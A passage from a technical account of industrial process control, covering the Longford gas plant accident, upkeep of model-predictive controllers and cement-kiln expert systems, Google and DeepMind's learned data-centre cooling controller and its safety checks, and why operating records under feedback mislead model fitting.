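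Others give the move more weight. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who was an expert witness at the inquiry, argues in *Lessons from Longford* that the absence of engineers had long-term consequences that contributed to the accident (summarised in Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis*, 2019). The Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers, still lists the move among the significant contributors, and notes that the engineers came to understand the plant less well too.

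The best evidence for Hopkins's view comes from the months before the accident. The Commission thought that regular monitoring by qualified engineers would very probably have picked up the warning signs, including cold absorbers, high liquid levels and long periods of running in alarm. The plant had also lost its hot oil on 28 August, four weeks before the accident, and nobody reported it. On the morning of the accident, an engineer in Melbourne could have helped only if someone at the plant had recognised the danger or described the ice on the pipes.

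But the operators could have gained the missing knowledge without a resident engineer, through better training or the hazard study. A maintenance fitter who had learned about the danger in the Navy recognised it when he saw the ice, and left the area just before the explosion.

Conlin and O'Meara (2004), in *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements*, found that Longford's panel operator spent part of that morning testing alarms with a pumping station 80 kilometres away. He was also helping to shut down other equipment, a task he said perhaps deserved a much lower priority. They also found that earlier blockages by hydrates, which are ice-like solids, had led the crew to blame hydrates for other upsets. An outsider who was shown the right data might have questioned that habit.

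### Why a controller needs upkeep

Longford's engineers had to watch a changing process, and MPC adds a model that must be updated as the process changes. Many engineers describe each pair of input and output variables with three numbers: the gain *K*, the delay *θ* and the time constant *τ*. If an input changes by Δ*u* at *t* = 0, the output has moved by *K*·Δ*u*·(1 − e^(−(*t*−*θ*)/*τ*)) at any time *t* after the delay. More complex models can fit better, but Forbes and colleagues note that people who aren't control specialists can judge whether these three numbers are plausible.

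Suppose one extra tonne of reflux an hour once cooled the top of the column by 0.5 °C. A controller that still assumes this adds 4 tonnes an hour when the top is 2 °C too hot. If the column now runs at a lower feed rate and each extra tonne cools the top by 1 °C, the temperature falls by 4 °C and ends up 2 °C too low. If the controller corrects the whole error each time and waits for the column to settle, the temperature will swing between 2 °C too hot and 2 °C too cold indefinitely. If each extra tonne instead cools the top by only 0.25 °C, the same correction removes half the error. Engineers can reduce the swings by raising the penalty on large moves, but this also slows every correction.

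Exchangers foul, catalysts decay, feeds vary and companies modify equipment, so some of these gains will change. Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the industry, writes in *Switching off* that commercial controllers tolerate some model error but perform worse as it grows.

Updating the model takes skilled work even with good software. Forbes and colleagues, two of whom worked at the oil company Saudi Aramco, describe a test on a reformer, a refinery unit that makes high-octane petrol components. Software moved seven inputs in small steps for about four days while the controller kept running, then estimated new models and ranked them from 1 to 5. An engineer still had to choose which stretches of data to trust and work out what had changed in the plant. They argue that an engineer who can't explain the change has limited ability to support the new model.

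A neural network fitted while a mill's lining is new also becomes less accurate as the lining wears. Engineers can detect the decline by comparing its predictions with measurements, but the network doesn't have the three numbers, so they cannot correct one gain by hand. They have to retrain it, which requires enough records from the worn mill.

Operators' adjustments can disable a controller even when its model is good. Boder was once called in to a refinery's catalytic cracker whose optimiser had been off for a long time. Over time the operators had tightened the limits on nearly every flow, temperature and pressure. Each change probably seemed sensible to the shift that made it, but together they left the controllers no room to optimise. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

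*Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations*, a conference abstract from 2013, describes how a controller can fall out of use. Within months of the vendor tuning it and leaving, operators return to old habits, or blame the controller for an incident it did not cause, and switch it off. The engineers are busy elsewhere, and eventually nobody remembers that the plant has it.

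### How many fall out of use

The published figures measure different things. According to Control Global, companies that do not regularly maintain their models switch off about 65 percent of advanced control projects in the second and third years. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* says that MPC and optimisation software commonly deliver only half their original value within three years. Honeywell's *Sustaining Advanced Process Control Benefits with Digital Twin Enabled Platforms* cites a user survey that found an average loss of 30 to 50 percent over the same period.

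Figures for time in use look much better. The same *Oil & Gas Journal* article gives an average of 86 percent from a survey that Shell reported and 77 percent from a study of ethylene plants, which would mean the controllers were off for about 51 and 84 days a year. The 65 percent covers only neglected controllers, so these figures do not contradict it. Time in use also overstates how much work the controllers do. On Boder's cracker, a controller could have been on all day with nearly every variable at its limit and still have counted as 100 percent in use.

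At the other extreme, Mipac's *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing* cites McKinsey for the claim that some industrial companies have fewer than 10 percent of their advanced controllers active or properly optimised, though "some" could mean a handful of the worst. Honeywell sells monitoring software and Mipac sells engineering services, so both benefit if customers worry about decay. A more modest figure comes from a survey in Japan, cited by Forbes and colleagues, in which 33 percent of MPC users called their response to deteriorating performance a major problem. Decay is common, but none of these figures gives a reliable rate for the whole industry.

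### Cement makers try neural networks and lose their expert systems

Cement plants wear quickly, which makes them a hard test for a fitted model. Schmidt and Geibel date the first comprehensive black-box kiln controller to 2001. The German company Powitec combined an adaptive form of MPC with machine learning. A camera monitored the burner flame, software predicted the free lime, and the controller adjusted the fuel. The system ran a kiln for more than 24 hours without anyone intervening. Leube in Austria and Märker in Germany were early users, and ABB, F. L. Smidth, Rockwell and others soon offered model-based controllers too.

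According to Schmidt and Geibel, many companies have since returned to fuzzy rules and use fitted models mainly to estimate quantities they cannot measure directly. They blame wear and variation in the linings, grinding balls, fuels and raw materials. Schmidt adds in *Bringing The Best Of Both* that a model whose input signals drift may work for some days and then lose performance permanently.

Both articles come from KIMA Process Control, which has supplied nearly 200 rule-based systems and competes with the sellers of neural networks. Neither gives the number of companies that went back. The industry may have mixed the methods instead. Zermane and Mouss, in *Internet and Fuzzy Based Control System for Rotary Kiln*, describe a later F. L. Smidth product that can use expert rules, fuzzy logic, neural networks or MPC, depending on the task. KIMA's explanation is still plausible, because a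 written rule such as "if the kiln is cooling, add fuel" remains roughly right as the lining wears, while a fitted gain may not.

A plant sold to a new owner could lose its rule-based controller even if its operators could read every rule. After the cement groups Lafarge and Holcim merged in 2015, they sold a number of plants. Many of these had to switch off their expert systems, Lafarge's LUCIE or Holcim's MILLMASTER, when they left the group. Schmidt and Geibel explain that both systems depended on regular visits by experts from the groups' technology centres to keep them running well. Licensing may also have played a part.

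The building-materials company CRH bought the German plants and hired KIMA to equip their ball mills. CRH wanted a system that site staff could handle more easily, without regular outside maintenance. KIMA says it needs no more than five days on site to commission a mill and does the rest remotely. A plant that leaves its group's technology centre may therefore still rely on a remote supplier during commissioning.

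KIMA also presents it as an advantage that operators need to see little more than an on/off switch. That makes the system easy to use, but it gives them no way to tell a bad sensor from a wrong limit. At a mill in Dunkirk, KIMA's system runs the plant unmanned every weekend, and the operations manager says the plant would be hard to run for long without the system.

### How remote support works

Saudi Aramco, for example, has a small central group of specialists for its refineries and other plants. In 2015, according to Forbes and colleagues, the company had more than 100 MPC controllers at 20 sites. Engineers at each site check every day or week whether the controllers are on and how many variables are stuck at their limits. The central group examines the models, typically every month or quarter, and reports to management on the controllers' use and financial benefit. Software collects the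 data from each plant's stored history.

Similar monitoring covers ordinary control loops. Shah (2019) reports that BASF applied it to more than 30,000 loops at Ludwigshafen and 10,000 at Antwerp, and that Saudi Aramco applied it to about 15,000. These are too many to watch by eye, but software can search them for patterns, such as a flow that stays flat and then jumps as the valve signal climbs, which suggests a sticking valve. A technician at the plant still has to confirm the fault and repair the valve.

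Other arrangements also allow remote control. Zermane and Mouss designed a system for an Algerian cement kiln that lets users diagnose alarms and operate the process over the internet. They argue that it saves the time and cost of arranging visas and flights for a visiting expert.

The main argument for remote support is that specialists are scarce. Forbes and colleagues say that good control engineers, who must understand both the process and control theory, are becoming rare, and that the shortage is making MPC users more dependent on vendors. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* reports that some companies lack the staff to maintain their controllers. A central specialist also gains experience faster. If a fault occurs once in 20 years at each plant, an engineer at one site may see it once or twice in a career, while a group watching 20 plants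 will see it about once a year.

That experience helps most with slow decay, such as a model that has drifted since spring, which a quarterly review can find. But at Longford, only four hours passed between the pumps stopping and the explosion. To help with an upset that fast, a remote engineer needs live data, someone at the plant who knows when to call, and time to answer.

Remote staff also depend on what local people tell them, because the operating record seldom shows why an operator made a change. At Saudi Aramco, Forbes and colleagues saw clearly better use of MPC at sites where operators had basic training in it and talked regularly with engineers. This is the company's own experience, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a central group works better alongside informed operators than in place of them.

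Support can also end when a company sells a plant, as the cement cases show, or when a supplier drops a product. Learned controllers carry the same risk because their suppliers may help revise them, as Yokogawa did at Yokkaichi. A buyer can reduce the risk by obtaining the right to keep using the controller, along with the models, the test data and the training needed to change them.

A remote connection gives attackers another way into the plant, and the danger depends on what the connection allows. If an expert can operate a kiln over the internet, someone who steals the expert's password can too. A link that only sends data out of the plant is much safer, but the expert then has to rely on site staff to make any change. Security measures can also hinder monitoring. Forbes and colleagues report that companies' increasingly complex networks have made it harder to reach the data it needs.

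Engineers can also design a controller so that more of the diagnosis stays on site. Forbes and colleagues recommend considering several small MPC controllers instead of one large one, because staff can judge each more easily and switch one off while the rest keep running. Small controllers and the simple three-number models may perform somewhat worse at commissioning, but a plant with one part-time control engineer may well recover that loss within a few years because its staff can keep the controllers working.

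## Google's data-centre cooling, 2014 to 2026

Some cement plants had to switch off their expert systems when they lost the specialists who maintained them. Google faced less of this risk with its learned cooling controller because it owned the data centres and built the controller with its AI subsidiary, DeepMind. As a result, most of the evidence on how well the controller worked comes from Google.

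Servers heat the air. Air handlers blow that air over coils filled with cold water and return it to the aisles in front of the servers. The warmed water goes outside to cooling towers, where evaporation cools it. In hot weather it also goes to chillers, large refrigeration machines that use much more electricity than the towers. Without enough cooling, servers slow down or are damaged.

The usual measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.12, cooling and other overheads use 12 units of energy for every 100 the computing equipment uses. Google's average fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, but progress had slowed by then.

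### A model for operators to consult, 2014

*Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, a 2014 paper by Google engineer Jim Gao, describes a neural network that predicts power usage effectiveness (PUE) from 19 inputs. These include the server load, the number of pumps, cooling towers and chillers running, several setpoints, and weather conditions such as wind direction. The network has five hidden layers of 50 units each. Gao trained it on 70 percent of 184,435 records, taken every five minutes over nearly two years.

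On the remaining records the average error was 0.004, or about 0.4 percent of a PUE of 1.1. But better cooling could reduce only the overhead, which is 0.1 at that PUE, and the error is about 4 percent of that. The test was also easier than real use, such as predicting a summer that the network has never seen. Gao shuffled the records before dividing them, so about nine in ten test records had a neighbour in the training data from five minutes earlier or later. Gao found larger errors at PUEs above 1.14, where he had few records.

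Engineers could change one input in the model, hold the rest constant and see how the PUE changed. Running more cooling towers lowered it. The power a fan needs rises with the cube of its speed, so two towers with fans at half speed use 2 × (½)³, or a quarter, of the power of one at full speed. Running more chillers raised the PUE, because chillers are inefficient at low load.

Staff used these predictions to choose settings. The model predicted that making the cooling water 3 °F (1.7 °C) warmer would lower the PUE by about 0.005, and three weeks of operation confirmed this for periods when the towers ran without chillers. When electrical work forced one site to move about 40 percent of its server traffic elsewhere for several days, the team used simulations and local expertise to find settings that lowered the PUE by about 0.02.

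The model also helped find faulty readings. Google had decided in 2011 to include natural gas in its PUE, but the new gas meters did not all report in the same units. Some sent one pulse for every 1,000 cubic feet, while others used ratios of 1:1 or 1:100. Local operations teams noticed that whenever the site burned gas, the measured PUE was 0.02 to 0.1 higher than the prediction, a gap 5 to 25 times the model's average error.

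This check worked because gas use was not one of the 19 inputs, so the wrong units distorted the measured PUE but did not affect the prediction. Similarly, a mass balance at Texas City would have given a level that did not depend on the faulty transmitter. A fault in one of the inputs would have been harder to trace because it would have distorted the prediction.

### Advice that operators carried out, 2016

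Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, announced a system that recommended actions to operators, who vetted them and carried them out. According to Google, one group of neural networks predicted the average future PUE, and two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not push the data centre past its limits.

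Google reported up to 40 percent less energy for cooling and 15 percent less overhead. The two figures are consistent if cooling made up three-eighths of the overhead. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, a 15 percent cut in overhead would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and save 1.6 percent of all the electricity used. That saving is valuable to a company of Google's size, but it is much smaller than 40 percent. Later reports have often confused the figures. VentureBeat, for example, described a 15 percent reduction in the PUE itself, which would lower it from 1.12 to 0.95. This is impossible because a data centre cannot use less energy in total than its computers do.

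The published evidence was a graph of one typical test day at one data centre, with the recommendations switched on and then off. Comparing a building with itself is a good test design, but one day shows little about other seasons. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says that Lazic and colleagues, a team at Google, criticised the 40 percent figure because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it. Lazic and colleagues do not make this criticism in their paper, though it would be fair.

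### Direct control, 2018

Operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting controller, which sends its actions straight to the plant.

Every five minutes the controller collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The controller discards actions that would break a safety limit or whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, then picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. It runs in the cloud and sends the chosen action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a second set of limits before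 applying it.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested a similar algorithm in two commercial buildings and describe its calculations in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The algorithm samples 100,000 permitted actions and uses a group of neural networks to predict the effects of each. The networks all learn from the same data, but they start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. As a result, their predictions tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones.

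If *μ* is the average of their predictions and *σ* the spread, the algorithm keeps an action only if *μ* + *ασ* for each limited quantity, such as a temperature, stays within its limit. Among the remaining actions it normally chooses the one with the lowest *μ* + *ασ* for energy. A larger *α* makes it more cautious. In this invented example, *α* is 2 and the temperature limit is 27 °C:

| Action | Predicted power (kW) | Power plus margin (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°C) | Temperature plus margin (°C) | Result |
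|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present settings | 500 ± 5 | 510 | 25.0 ± 0.2 | 25.4 | Allowed |
| Add a tower and slow the fans | 460 ± 10 | 480 | 25.5 ± 0.3 | 26.1 | Chosen |
| Let the water get warmer | 430 ± 10 | 450 | 26.6 ± 0.4 | 27.4 | Removed |
| Use a combination rarely tried before | 420 ± 50 | 520 | 25.0 ± 0.5 | 26.0 | Allowed |

The last action has the lowest predicted power, but the networks' predictions for it differ so much that it ranks below even the present settings. Google's controller removes such actions instead of just ranking them lower.

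Gamble and Gao report that the energy saving rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. They measured the energy used per unit of cooling against a historical baseline, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 40 percent figure from 2016. Google had restricted the controller to a narrower range of settings for safety and expected this to reduce the savings somewhat.

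Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data, which grew from roughly 12 million training examples to over 80 million. One snapshot every five minutes would give a site only about 79,000 examples in nine months, so Google must have counted them in some other way. The graph shows a trailing twelve-month average. If its early points included months before direct control, part of the rise came from those months dropping out of the average. Weather and equipment changes could also have contributed. Gamble and Gao do not give a comparison with days when the controller was off, which would have helped to separate these causes.

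### What the eight safety mechanisms can catch

Google lists eight safety mechanisms and describes most of them in a single line. The last two columns below are inferences from those descriptions:

| Mechanism | What it can catch or limit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of the safety limits | A measured temperature or pressure outside its limit, whatever the cause | A true temperature outside its limit when the sensor reads normal; energy wasted within the limits |
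| Automatic switch to a neutral state after a violation | A controller that is making things worse | The first violation, which has already happened; a failed pump or fan |
| Smooth transfer during the switch | Sudden changes that could upset the equipment | Any fault that the other mechanisms have not detected |
| Two checks on each action, in the cloud and on site | A command outside the permitted range, including one corrupted on the way | A permitted command that is wrong in the circumstances; a mistake in both sets of limits |
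| Constant communication between cloud and site | A lost connection | False data sent over a working connection |
| Estimates of uncertainty | Weather, loads or settings unlike those in the records | A false reading that looks ordinary |
| Rules as a backup | Loss of the learned controller | Faults in sensors and equipment that the rules also depend on |
| Human override | Anything a person notices and understands in time | Anything that nobody notices |

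Together these safeguards protect well against a controller that behaves strangely, as long as the plant and its instruments are working. A lost connection or an extreme command should cause little trouble.

These safeguards are less effective against a false but plausible reading. If the sensor on the cold-water pipe reads 2 °C too low, the controller lets the water get warmer than intended. Each command is within the permitted range, so it passes both checks. The networks' predictions agree because the reading looks like thousands of others in the records. The monitoring reacts only if the reading from another sensor, perhaps in a server aisle, crosses its own limit. The backup rules then take over, but they may well use the same faulty sensor.

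Comparing instruments with one another would catch this fault earlier. In 2014 Gao proposed using the difference between actual and predicted performance for automatic alerts and troubleshooting, as with the gas meters. Such a check is not on Google's list, although the continuous monitoring may include one.

If a tower fan stops, the temperature readings remain accurate and the controller can respond at its next cycle, up to five minutes later. But if it has few records of the plant running with a broken fan, it may overestimate how much cooling the remaining equipment will provide. The uncertainty estimate should help if the inputs reflect the failure. If the controller receives only the command sent to the fan, as with the valve at Milford Haven, the fan will appear to be working normally.

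### What operators learned, and what surprised them

The operators told Gamble and Gao that they had learned new practices from the advisory system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. In Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao says engineers had not thought of doing this or of reducing the flow of water that carries heat away, because the conventional approach was to increase it.

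Yet Gao's own paper had shown in 2014 that running more cooling towers was more efficient, and had explained why. Perhaps the finding had not reached the people who ran the sites, or they had not applied it to other equipment. The paper also shows that running more chillers raised the PUE, so an operator who has learned only to spread the load could waste energy by starting an extra chiller. To apply the lesson safely, an operator needs to know that spreading the load saves power when it lets fans run slower, but wastes power when it leaves chillers lightly loaded.

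Once it ran the cooling directly, the controller learned to produce colder water than normal in winter, which cut the energy needed for cooling inside the building. Dan Fuenffinger, a data-centre operator at Google, called this "amazing". The colder water presumably let pumps or fans do less work. In 2014 Gao had found an advantage in making the water warmer. Both findings can be right, because the best temperature depends on the weather and on what the rest of the plant is doing, but an operator relying on the 2014 result would have wrongly expected warmer water to save energy in this case.

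Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that on another occasion the controller changed the settings at a site in the Midwest during a tornado watch. The operators found the change counterintuitive, but on closer scrutiny it turned out to be the right way to save energy in those conditions.

These episodes show that operators could sometimes understand an action afterwards, but not that they could have predicted it. Google published no test of whether operators could predict the controller's next action or run the cooling plant without it. The few remarks from operators that Google published appeared in its own announcements, where a company is unlikely to include complaints about a new system.

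Direct control may also have reduced how much operators learned from the system. An operator who carries out a recommendation has to read it and change the settings, which gives them a reason to ask why. A controller on a five-minute cycle makes 288 decisions a day, far too many for anyone to study. VentureBeat quotes Fuenffinger as saying that automation allowed finer and more frequent actions with fewer mistakes. These gains came from removing the step through which operators had learned to spread the load.

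If Google's operators switch the controller off, automatic rules take over, so unlike operators on many process plants, they do not immediately have to run everything by hand. They mainly need to recognise when to switch it off. A manager could watch the system, see how confident it was in each change and intervene. But the confidence figure would not reveal the false water temperature in the example above, because the networks would agree with each other.

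The operators defined the safety limits in the cloud, so they should be able to find a wrong one. A bad prediction is harder to diagnose, because they would need to examine the networks and their training data. Gamble and Gao do not explain who does this or how long it takes.

### A simpler controller at Google

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reported a different experiment at a large Google data centre. The researchers controlled the fan speed and water valve of each of several dozen air handlers on the server floor, whereas DeepMind's system adjusted the plant that cools the water.

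They used MPC with a linear model, in which every effect is proportional to its cause:

*x*(*t*) = Σ *A*ₖ*x*(*t* − *k*) + Σ *B*ₖ*u*(*t* − *k*) + *C·d*(*t* − 1)

Here *x* stands for the temperatures and pressures, *u* for the fan speeds and valve positions, and *d* for the server load and the temperature of the incoming water. Each step lasts 30 seconds, and *k* runs from 1 to 5, so the model uses the last two and a half minutes of data.

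Each prediction depends only on nearby equipment. Predicted air pressure, for example, depends on the fans of up to ten air handlers. An engineer can therefore look up one fan's predicted effect on the pressure and compare it with a test on the floor. The model has many such numbers, but each has a clear meaning, unlike the weights in Gao's five-layer network. Lazic and colleagues also used the median of each group of neighbouring sensors, so that one failed sensor would have little effect. If three sensors read 24, 24.2 and 31 °C, the median is 24.2 °C.

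To get training data, they let the fans and valves vary at random for three hours, within ranges that past operation had shown to be safe. They compared the resulting model with two others by letting each control the floor for about a day:

| Training data | Cost of control |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random variation | 110.2 |
| One week of records from the existing PID loops | 117.9 |
| Three hours of a controller's own best guesses, with no deliberate variation | 140.4 |

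The costs are in the controller's own units, for periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets. The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the three hours but produced a worse controller. The PID loops had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. If the difference was always 5 °C, for example, a model could predict the air temperature almost perfectly by adding 5 to the water temperature, without learning what the valve does, which an optimiser needs to know.

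The best model lowered the cost from 142.2 to 116.7, or 18 percent, compared with the PID loops. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* presents this as a cost reduction, but the units only approximate the price of power and water. In dollars, the new controller saved 6 percent with the same temperature targets as the PID loops, and about 9 percent when it directly regulated the air in front of the servers. The PID loops were cheaper when the water was cool and the server load low. The comparison used one day of data from the new controller and one week from the old, and Lazic and colleagues say that a precise figure would require longer experiments.

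The 9 percent is not comparable with DeepMind's 30 percent, because the two controllers ran different equipment. In the published NIPS reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), one reviewer asked for an experimental comparison with DeepMind's system, or at least a discussion of why one was impossible. The paper has no such experiment. It is therefore unclear how much of Google's saving required neural networks, and how much a model that engineers can read would have achieved.

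### Whether the 2018 system was reinforcement learning

Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning", but ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* likens their method to the reinforcement learning in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Luo and colleagues, who include several DeepMind researchers, call their own method reinforcement learning and say its core algorithm is similar to the one that cools Google's data centres.

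There is a good argument for the label "reinforcement learning". The method often relies on an action value, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines as the expected return from taking a given action and then following a fixed policy. A network that predicts future energy use after each possible action estimates something very similar. If engineers then retrain it on the results of the actions it selected, its policy can improve over time.

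But MPC also predicts the outcomes of actions and chooses the best. The two methods overlap enough that Lazic and colleagues call their MPC "model-based reinforcement learning".

Whether the controller experiments on the plant matters more to operators than the label. The algorithm in Luo and colleagues' paper sometimes deliberately picks an action with an uncertain result to learn from it, whereas Google's controller, as Gamble and Gao describe it, rules out uncertain actions. A comparison with AlphaGo is therefore misleading if it suggests that Google's controller learned by trial and error on working servers.

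### What runs today

In 2018 Gao told Trellis that direct control was live in multiple data centres and that Google planned to extend it to more. In its January issue, Data Centre Magazine (2026) instead describes a system that makes recommendations for human operators to review and carry out, with more automation planned. That description matches the advisory system of 2016, and the article's savings figures also date from 2016. The description is most likely out of date, though Google may have gone back to an advisory system at some sites.

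Google's recent publications do not settle the question. *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, Google's current page on data-centre sustainability, gives an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025 but does not mention learned cooling control. Neither do the highlights of its *2026 Environmental Report*. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a Google paper by Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026), discusses efficient models, chips and data centres but does not mention learned cooling control in its section on efficiency. In the Google podcast *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, however, one of the company's senior engineers talks about using AI to optimise cooling plants.

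Google's average PUE fell from 1.12 to 1.09 between 2013 and 2025, which is a quarter less overhead. Learned control at every site could have produced part of that fall, but so could newer buildings and better equipment, so the PUE figures do not show whether learned control contributed. Google's last clear statement that the controller acts directly on the plant is from 2018.

### Evidence from other data centres

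Other companies have built similar systems. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller for airflow setpoints, which strongly affect fan energy and water use. Like Google's posts, it is a company's account of its own system.

Research outside Google suggests that savings are possible but usually smaller than 40 percent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 trial by Zhan and colleagues in which offline reinforcement learning saved 14 to 21 percent of energy in a working data centre. It also describes classical optimisation based on physical equations as transparent and well suited to cooling systems, but absent from research on data centres. So there is little evidence on whether learned controllers beat the best method that engineers could check by hand.

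*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a review from September 2026, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments. Simulations with simplified loads exaggerate the savings, and in the field learned controllers have performed worse as conditions changed. According to Luo and colleagues, cooling demand in Google's data centres is relatively stable. A chemical plant that changes its feed or product is therefore likely to be a harder case.

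*AI cooling optimization* (2026), by Uptime Institute, a firm that advises data-centre operators, warns that the double-digit savings often quoted are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at other sites. Google's 40 percent is still the industry's best-known benchmark after ten years. A company considering such a controller would learn more from alternating it with the existing controls at its own site, through at least one summer and one winter, than from that figure.

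## What operating records can and cannot teach a controller, 2021 to 2025

In Google's experiment with air handlers, a week of records from ordinary PID loops produced a worse model than three hours of random fan and valve movements, because the loops always responded the same way. This problem can affect any controller that learns from a plant's operating record, and good control can make it worse. Control engineers have known about it since the 1970s.

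### Why good control hides the effect of a valve

Suppose opening a steam valve by one unit makes a column 2 °C hotter. The temperature error is then *y* = 2*u* + *d*, where *u* is the valve move and *d* is the disturbance, the effect of everything else, such as a change in the feed. The operator always closes the valve by half a unit for every degree the column is too hot, so *u* = −0.5*y*.

When a disturbance of +4 °C hits the column, the operator closes the steam valve by 1 unit and the column settles 2 °C too hot; when the disturbance is −4 °C, the operator opens the valve by 1 unit and the column settles 2 °C too cold. In the log, a more open valve therefore always goes with a colder column, and a line through the points has a slope of −2 °C per unit of opening. Opening the valve by 1 unit actually heats the column by 2 °C, so anyone who took the slope as the valve's effect would wrongly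 conclude that steam cools the column.

Ten years of such records would give the same estimate, because every point lies on the same line. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) explains that a naive estimate of this kind returns the inverse of the feedback rule, which here is 1 ÷ (−0.5) = −2, so the slope describes the operator's behaviour rather than the valve's effect.

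The estimate improves if somebody also moves the valve at random. Suppose these random moves have variance *R* and are independent of the disturbance, which has variance *D*. The fitted slope is then (2*R* − 0.5*D*) ÷ (*R* + 0.25*D*). This follows from the feedback equations in Enqvist's Linköping University lecture, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*.

| Variance of random moves (*R* ÷ *D*) | Fitted effect of the valve | Variance of the temperature error (1 = no random moves) |
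|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 |
| ¼ | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | +1.2 | 5 |
| 4 | about +1.8 | 17 |

In the second row, the two influences cancel, so the valve appears to have no effect. The last column shows why plant staff resist such tests. When the random valve moves vary as much as the disturbance, the temperature is less steady than if the operator had left the valve alone, and the estimate of the valve's effect is still 40 percent too low.

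Engineers can correctly estimate a valve's effect on temperature from smaller random moves if they record each one separately from the operator's corrections. Suppose a random move of one unit shifts the valve by only half a unit on average, because the operator partly undoes it, and the temperature shifts by 1 °C. Dividing 1 °C by 0.5 units gives the true effect of 2 °C per unit. Smaller moves require more data but don't bias the estimate.

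Differences between operators also help reveal a valve's effect. Suppose the temperature error an hour from now will be 0.9 times the present error plus 0.4 times the valve move. With the same operator as before, each error in the log shrinks to 0.7 of its size every hour. The log would look the same if the valve had no effect and errors shrank at that rate on their own. Gustavsson and colleagues show that knowing the operator's rule exactly is not enough to distinguish these cases, but that switching between two rules is. If the night shift closes the valve by a full unit per degree, its errors shrink to 0.5 of their size every hour, and only the true values, 0.9 and 0.4, fit both shifts. A company that trains every shift to respond alike may get a steadier plant but less informative records.

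Methods that model the delays and disturbances along with the valve can, in many cases, recover the valve's true effect from records made under feedback, and the best experiment may even include feedback. But one generally cannot confirm from the records alone that the recovered model is right, because a wrong model may fit them equally well.

### Trials in two buildings

DeepMind and Google ran into this problem when they tested a learned controller in commercial buildings with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls. Luo and colleagues describe trials at two sites, a university plant that cooled several buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both trials compared the learned controller with rules that engineers had written from experience and basic physics.

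The learned controller used much the same method as the one in Google's data centres, but it had more equipment to switch and more limits to meet. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flows, and the numbers of pumps and cooling towers to run. It considered 100,000 combinations of settings, most of them close to the current ones, and all had to satisfy 59 limits on the settings themselves. An ensemble of ten neural networks predicted the average power use of each combination over the next 15 minutes. It also predicted the highest or lowest values of quantities such as water temperature, which were subject to 24 further limits.

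The controller normally chose among the combinations using the margins for disagreement already described, but in about one decision in 20, or 14 a day, it experimented, favouring promising combinations whose results were uncertain. The team retrained the networks daily on the new results.

A program can check the 59 limits with certainty before it sends a command, but its checks of the 24 are only as reliable as the predictions. If the controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or found no permitted combination, control returned to the old rules. The developers and Trane could also switch the controller off, and someone at Trane then had to switch it back on.

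The team wrote rules by hand for how many chillers to run and let the networks choose the rest. Chillers could start or stop at most once every two hours, so choosing how many to run required looking further ahead than the networks' 15 minutes. The saving therefore came from a combination of learned control and engineers' rules.

The learned controller and the old rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each ran on every weekday about equally often. The team excluded the two hours after every handover so that water cooled under one controller would not count towards the other's results. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

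The learned controller used 9 percent less energy than the old rules at one site and 13 percent less at the other. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with last year's bills, because both controllers ran with nearly the same weather, equipment and occupants. The comparison was also fair to the old rules, since engineers had tuned them shortly before the trials. At the site with published figures, the learned controller stayed within the limits about as often as the rules did.

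The trial covered only three months of the year, and the published breakdown runs from 19 July to 1 November 2021. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment has capacity to spare. They also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes or the arrival of autumn may have caused this growth, but the trial cannot separate their effects.

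Part of the saving came from keeping the water from the cooling towers colder, a choice that an engineer can understand. The old rules held that water at a fixed temperature setpoint. The learned controller usually chose a lower one, which used more power in the towers but saved even more in the chillers. An improved rule might have captured some of that gain, but the trial did not include one.

### Why the early models ignored the controls

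The team began with less than a year of records made under the old rules. Because the rules were fixed, many settings never changed. A network could therefore predict power use well from the weather and the load alone, and the early networks often ignored the settings.

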